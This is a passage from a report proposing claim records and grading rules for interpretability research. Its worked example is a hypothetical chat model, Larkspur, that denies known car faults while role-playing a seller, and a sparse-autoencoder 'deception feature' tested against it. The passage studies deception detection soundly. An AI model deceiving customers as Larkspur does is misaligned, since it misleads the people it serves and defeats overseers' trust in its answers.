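Lan and colleagues propose a system with three parts. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, where anyone could add to them at any time. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, which it could revise as the field changed. Software would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn anyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. After Leask and colleagues published their result, people could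 have used a system like this to find out which papers to reread.

Sample guidelines include running a method on a random model and testing it on randomly chosen data instead of favourable examples. Another guideline concerns features that stay inactive when they should respond, which can happen when a more specific feature has taken over some of the cases. A researcher who says that a feature represents deception should therefore count how many deceptive answers fail to activate it, as well as checking that the text that does activate it is about deception.

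The platform is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues admit that it would need many active users and say that nobody should trust the audit system until people have tested it. The long comment thread under Segerie's post shows that part of the idea already works informally, but a regulator would struggle to find the useful parts of that thread.

Anthropic uses a method that takes much less effort for early results. In its short research updates, including those of August 2025 and June 2026, it asks readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting. This is a good label, but it describes how mature the work is rather than how strong the claims are.

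The June update, for example, describes an SAE trained on the average activations over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its features to an ordinary SAE's as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The same label covers both results, so quoting only the 77% hides the difference between them.

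### One record for each claim

The claim record in the next table combines these proposals with the rules of argumentation. This combination is original to this report. It isn't a field standard, and nobody has tested it.

| Field | What the author writes | Closest existing proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact claim and grade | One sentence, with its grade on the claim scale | Joshi and colleagues' comparison of rungs |
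| Models and inputs covered | Model versions and kinds of prompt | Joshi and colleagues' limits on scope |
| Evidence | What the researchers did, what they measured and what they assumed | Lin and Liu's list of assumptions |
| Negative control and simplest rival method | A case where the method should find nothing, and the easiest other way to get the result | Lan and colleagues' null baselines, for the control |
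| What would refute it | A result, with a number fixed in advance | McCann's bars |
| What it doesn't show | Stronger claims that readers might infer | Mahale's list of claims not made |
| Date and later corrections | Dated additions, with the original left in place | Mahale's log of deviations |

An author who states a claim in the first field accepts the burden of proof for that claim only. Critics can then quote a dated sentence, which they need to meet the test for a fair charge of shifting. The author also can't easily say later that she meant something weaker. To make a stronger claim, she starts a new record with new evidence.

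A paper may contain dozens of claims, and writing a record for each would waste time. Authors need a record only for claims that appear in an abstract or press release, or that somebody else will rely on to make a decision.

### "We found the model's deception feature"

A hypothetical research team studying a chat model called Larkspur wants to announce, "We found the model's deception feature." "The" implies that there is only one such feature, "the model's" that Larkspur uses it, and "deception" that it stands for deceiving someone. Joshi and colleagues' codebook places a very similar sentence, "This feature represents the concept of deception", on the top rung of the ladder. On the claim scale, the team's announcement is at least a claim about mechanism, and a manager deciding whether to release the model might take it as a claim of reliable detection.

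The team has an SAE feature that is most active on text about scams, forged documents and cover stories. To test whether the feature affects behaviour, they write 200 prompts in which Larkspur plays a used-car seller and a customer asks about a fault the seller knows about. They run the prompts, then run them again with the feature suppressed.

| Larkspur's answer | Normal | Feature suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
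| Denies the fault | 124 | 70 |
| Admits the fault | 67 | 109 |
| Dodges the question | 9 | 21 |

Denials fall from 62% to 35%. Most of the 54 fewer denials correspond to extra admissions, but 12 correspond to extra dodges, so the team shouldn't describe the whole drop as an increase in honesty. The feature is also active in 71 of 100 short stories about con artists, which Larkspur writes at a user's request without deceiving anybody, so the feature can't be used by itself as a lie detector. The team records that the evidence supports an effect.

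| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Exact claim and grade | Suppressing feature 4,117 makes Larkspur deny a known fault less often when it plays a used-car seller. **Effect.** |
| Models and inputs covered | Larkspur 1.0; 200 English prompts about used cars |
| Evidence | Denials fell from 124 to 70 and admissions rose from 67 to 109. We assume that our graders can tell a denial from a dodge; two people agreed on 192 of 200 answers. |
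| Negative control and simplest rival method | Suppressing each of 20 other features with similar activity left 118 to 129 denials. Adding "Answer honestly" to the prompt left 48, fewer than our method did. |
| What would refute it | On 200 new prompts of this kind, denials fall by less than 10 percentage points, or by no more than with the other features. We set this limit before the experiment. |
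| What it doesn't show | That Larkspur uses this feature whenever it deceives, that no other feature matters, or that an inactive feature means an honest answer |
| Date and later corrections | 3 March: first version |

The rival method, a two-word instruction, reduced denials more than the intervention did. This result doesn't contradict the team's claim, because the team never said that its method was the best way to make Larkspur honest. But a paper that left out the comparison would mislead anyone thinking of using the feature for that purpose.

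The team can now write for three audiences without changing the grade.

The abstract reads, "Suppressing one sparse-autoencoder feature in Larkspur 1.0 reduced denials of a known fault from 62% to 35% on 200 used-car prompts, although an instruction to answer honestly reduced them to 24%."

In a press release, the claim could read, "Turning down one part of an AI model made it lie less often in a test where it played a used-car seller, but researchers can't use that part as a lie detector."

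A policy briefing could say, "Changing one internal part of one model reduced lying in one kind of test. This result isn't evidence that the developer can detect deception or that the model is safe to release."

The press sentence has no numbers and the briefing doesn't mention SAEs, but both describe a change to the model and a result in one test. The briefing also names the mistaken inference its readers are most likely to make.

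In May another team repeats the experiment with 200 prompts in which Larkspur sells insurance and knows about an exclusion in the policy. Denials fall only from 116 to 113. The original researchers add this result and its date to the last field. Their claim still stands because it covered only used cars, but the result would have seriously undermined the claim "we found the model's deception feature". If the company says on its sales page in June that it can "switch off deception", a critic can check the record and see that no experiment supports this.

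### What critics and journalists owe

Critics should quote the claim with its grade, argue against the claim as quoted, and date both the claim and the evidence against it. A critic who shows that Larkspur's feature misses most lies has refuted a claim of reliable detection, which the team never made. She can fairly use the same result against the sales page. If her evidence comes from an older model or an SAE design that researchers have since replaced, she should say so.

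testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, starts a critique of Goodfire's work in the right way, by setting out the company's three reasons for thinking that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. One is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a certain type of model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. The critic then recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A reader can check the figure and also see that it doesn't establish this larger aim.

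A critic's negative claim should have a record too. Filling in the "What it doesn't show" field makes it hard for the critic to go from "SAE probes lost on these tasks" to "SAEs are useless".

Journalists usually can't assess a claim themselves, but they can ask what the researchers changed in the model, what happened, and what they haven't tested. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, while Christopher Potts considered it little more than a hunch. Readers learn more from the story's example of a neuron in an old image classifier that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. A specific claim about one neuron is easier for them to judge than two strangers' opinions. The journalist could also have shown how much weight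 Cammarata put on the essay by adding that he himself called it a working hypothesis.

### Objections to the rules

**They slow exploration.** A researcher who has to predict every result before looking at a model will miss things she didn't think to predict. This would be a strong objection to a rule that covered all research, but a claim record is needed only when somebody wants others to rely on a result. Until then, a lab-meeting label is enough. Joshi and colleagues also say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work, and Lan and colleagues want only minimal requirements.

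Writing a plan also takes less time than it used to. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an AI agent that looks for unusual behaviour in models must name its statistical test, measure and baseline before it writes any queries. It then runs exactly one test, and keeps the same plan if it returns to that hypothesis. Fixing tests in advance does not prevent surprises. McCann credits three of the project's most useful results to thresholds that made vaguely disappointing results count as clear failures.

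**Usefulness matters more than identification.** Nanda's and Lindsey's teams now put practical problems first, and practical work can often be done without identification. Lin and Liu's norm wouldn't apply to such work as long as nobody made a causal claim.

But calling a method useful is also a claim, so it still needs a record, with its own kind of evidence. Lan and colleagues point out that people who say a model "steers well" have to define what that means and check whether their benchmark resembled real use. The record for a monitoring probe would contain error rates and a comparison with the simplest competing method, but it would not have to explain the mechanism.

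In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, seven AI graders agreed unanimously on the wording of only about a third of claims, but for 69.9% of claims they all agreed on what the method could establish. Much of the difficulty, then, lay in guessing what authors meant, and an author who states a grade removes most of the guesswork.

She could still choose a modest grade and keep an exciting title. A reader who notices the mismatch can ask her to change one or the other, which is easier than arguing about what "encodes" means. The six grades of the claim scale may also be hard to apply. Nobody has measured whether two people would give the same claim the same grade, and somebody should before a journal or regulator adopts the scale.

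The most serious objection is that people will fill in the form by rote, and experience in biology supports it. The MIAME standard of 2001 lists what researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 such papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to follow the standard. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They couldn't reproduce the other ten, mostly because the data weren't available. The journal's requirement had not ensured that authors supplied what others needed to reproduce their results.

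Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate. They are right, but this assumes reviewers have more time than they do. Reviewers could quickly check whether an entry would fit unchanged in a different paper, and if so, treat it as too vague. By this test, "our prompts may not be representative" is too vague, but "we tried only used-car prompts" is specific enough. The fields for the rival method and the refuting result are also harder to fake, because they require numbers that others can check. A conference could pick a few records at random each year and pay another team to attempt the refutation.

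Numbers can be uninformative too, as three of McCann's bars were. Researchers can sometimes catch this with a control for the scoring method itself. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies structural shortcuts in the data that researchers use to score descriptions of neurons. If a scorer can do well without reading a description, a high score is weak evidence that the description is right.

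**Claims written for the public need short words.** A newspaper can't print a seven-field table, and most readers wouldn't want one. But short sentences can express every grade, as these invented examples show.

| Grade | Short public wording |
| --- | --- |
| Pattern | "This part of the model is active when it reads about lies." |
| Effect | "Turning this part down made the model lie less in one test." |
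| Mechanism | "This is how the model came to lie in this test." |
| Coverage | "We found every part that helps the model lie in this test." |
| Reliable detection | "On the kinds of lie we tried, our test catches 95 in 100 and wrongly flags 2 honest answers in 100." |
| Guarantee | "Whatever you ask about the products on this list, the model won't lie." |

Careful wording won't stop every misreading, as Haber and colleagues found with the word "association". A writer who expects a particular mistake should therefore rule it out in plain words, as Larkspur's researchers did when they told the press that they hadn't found a lie detector.
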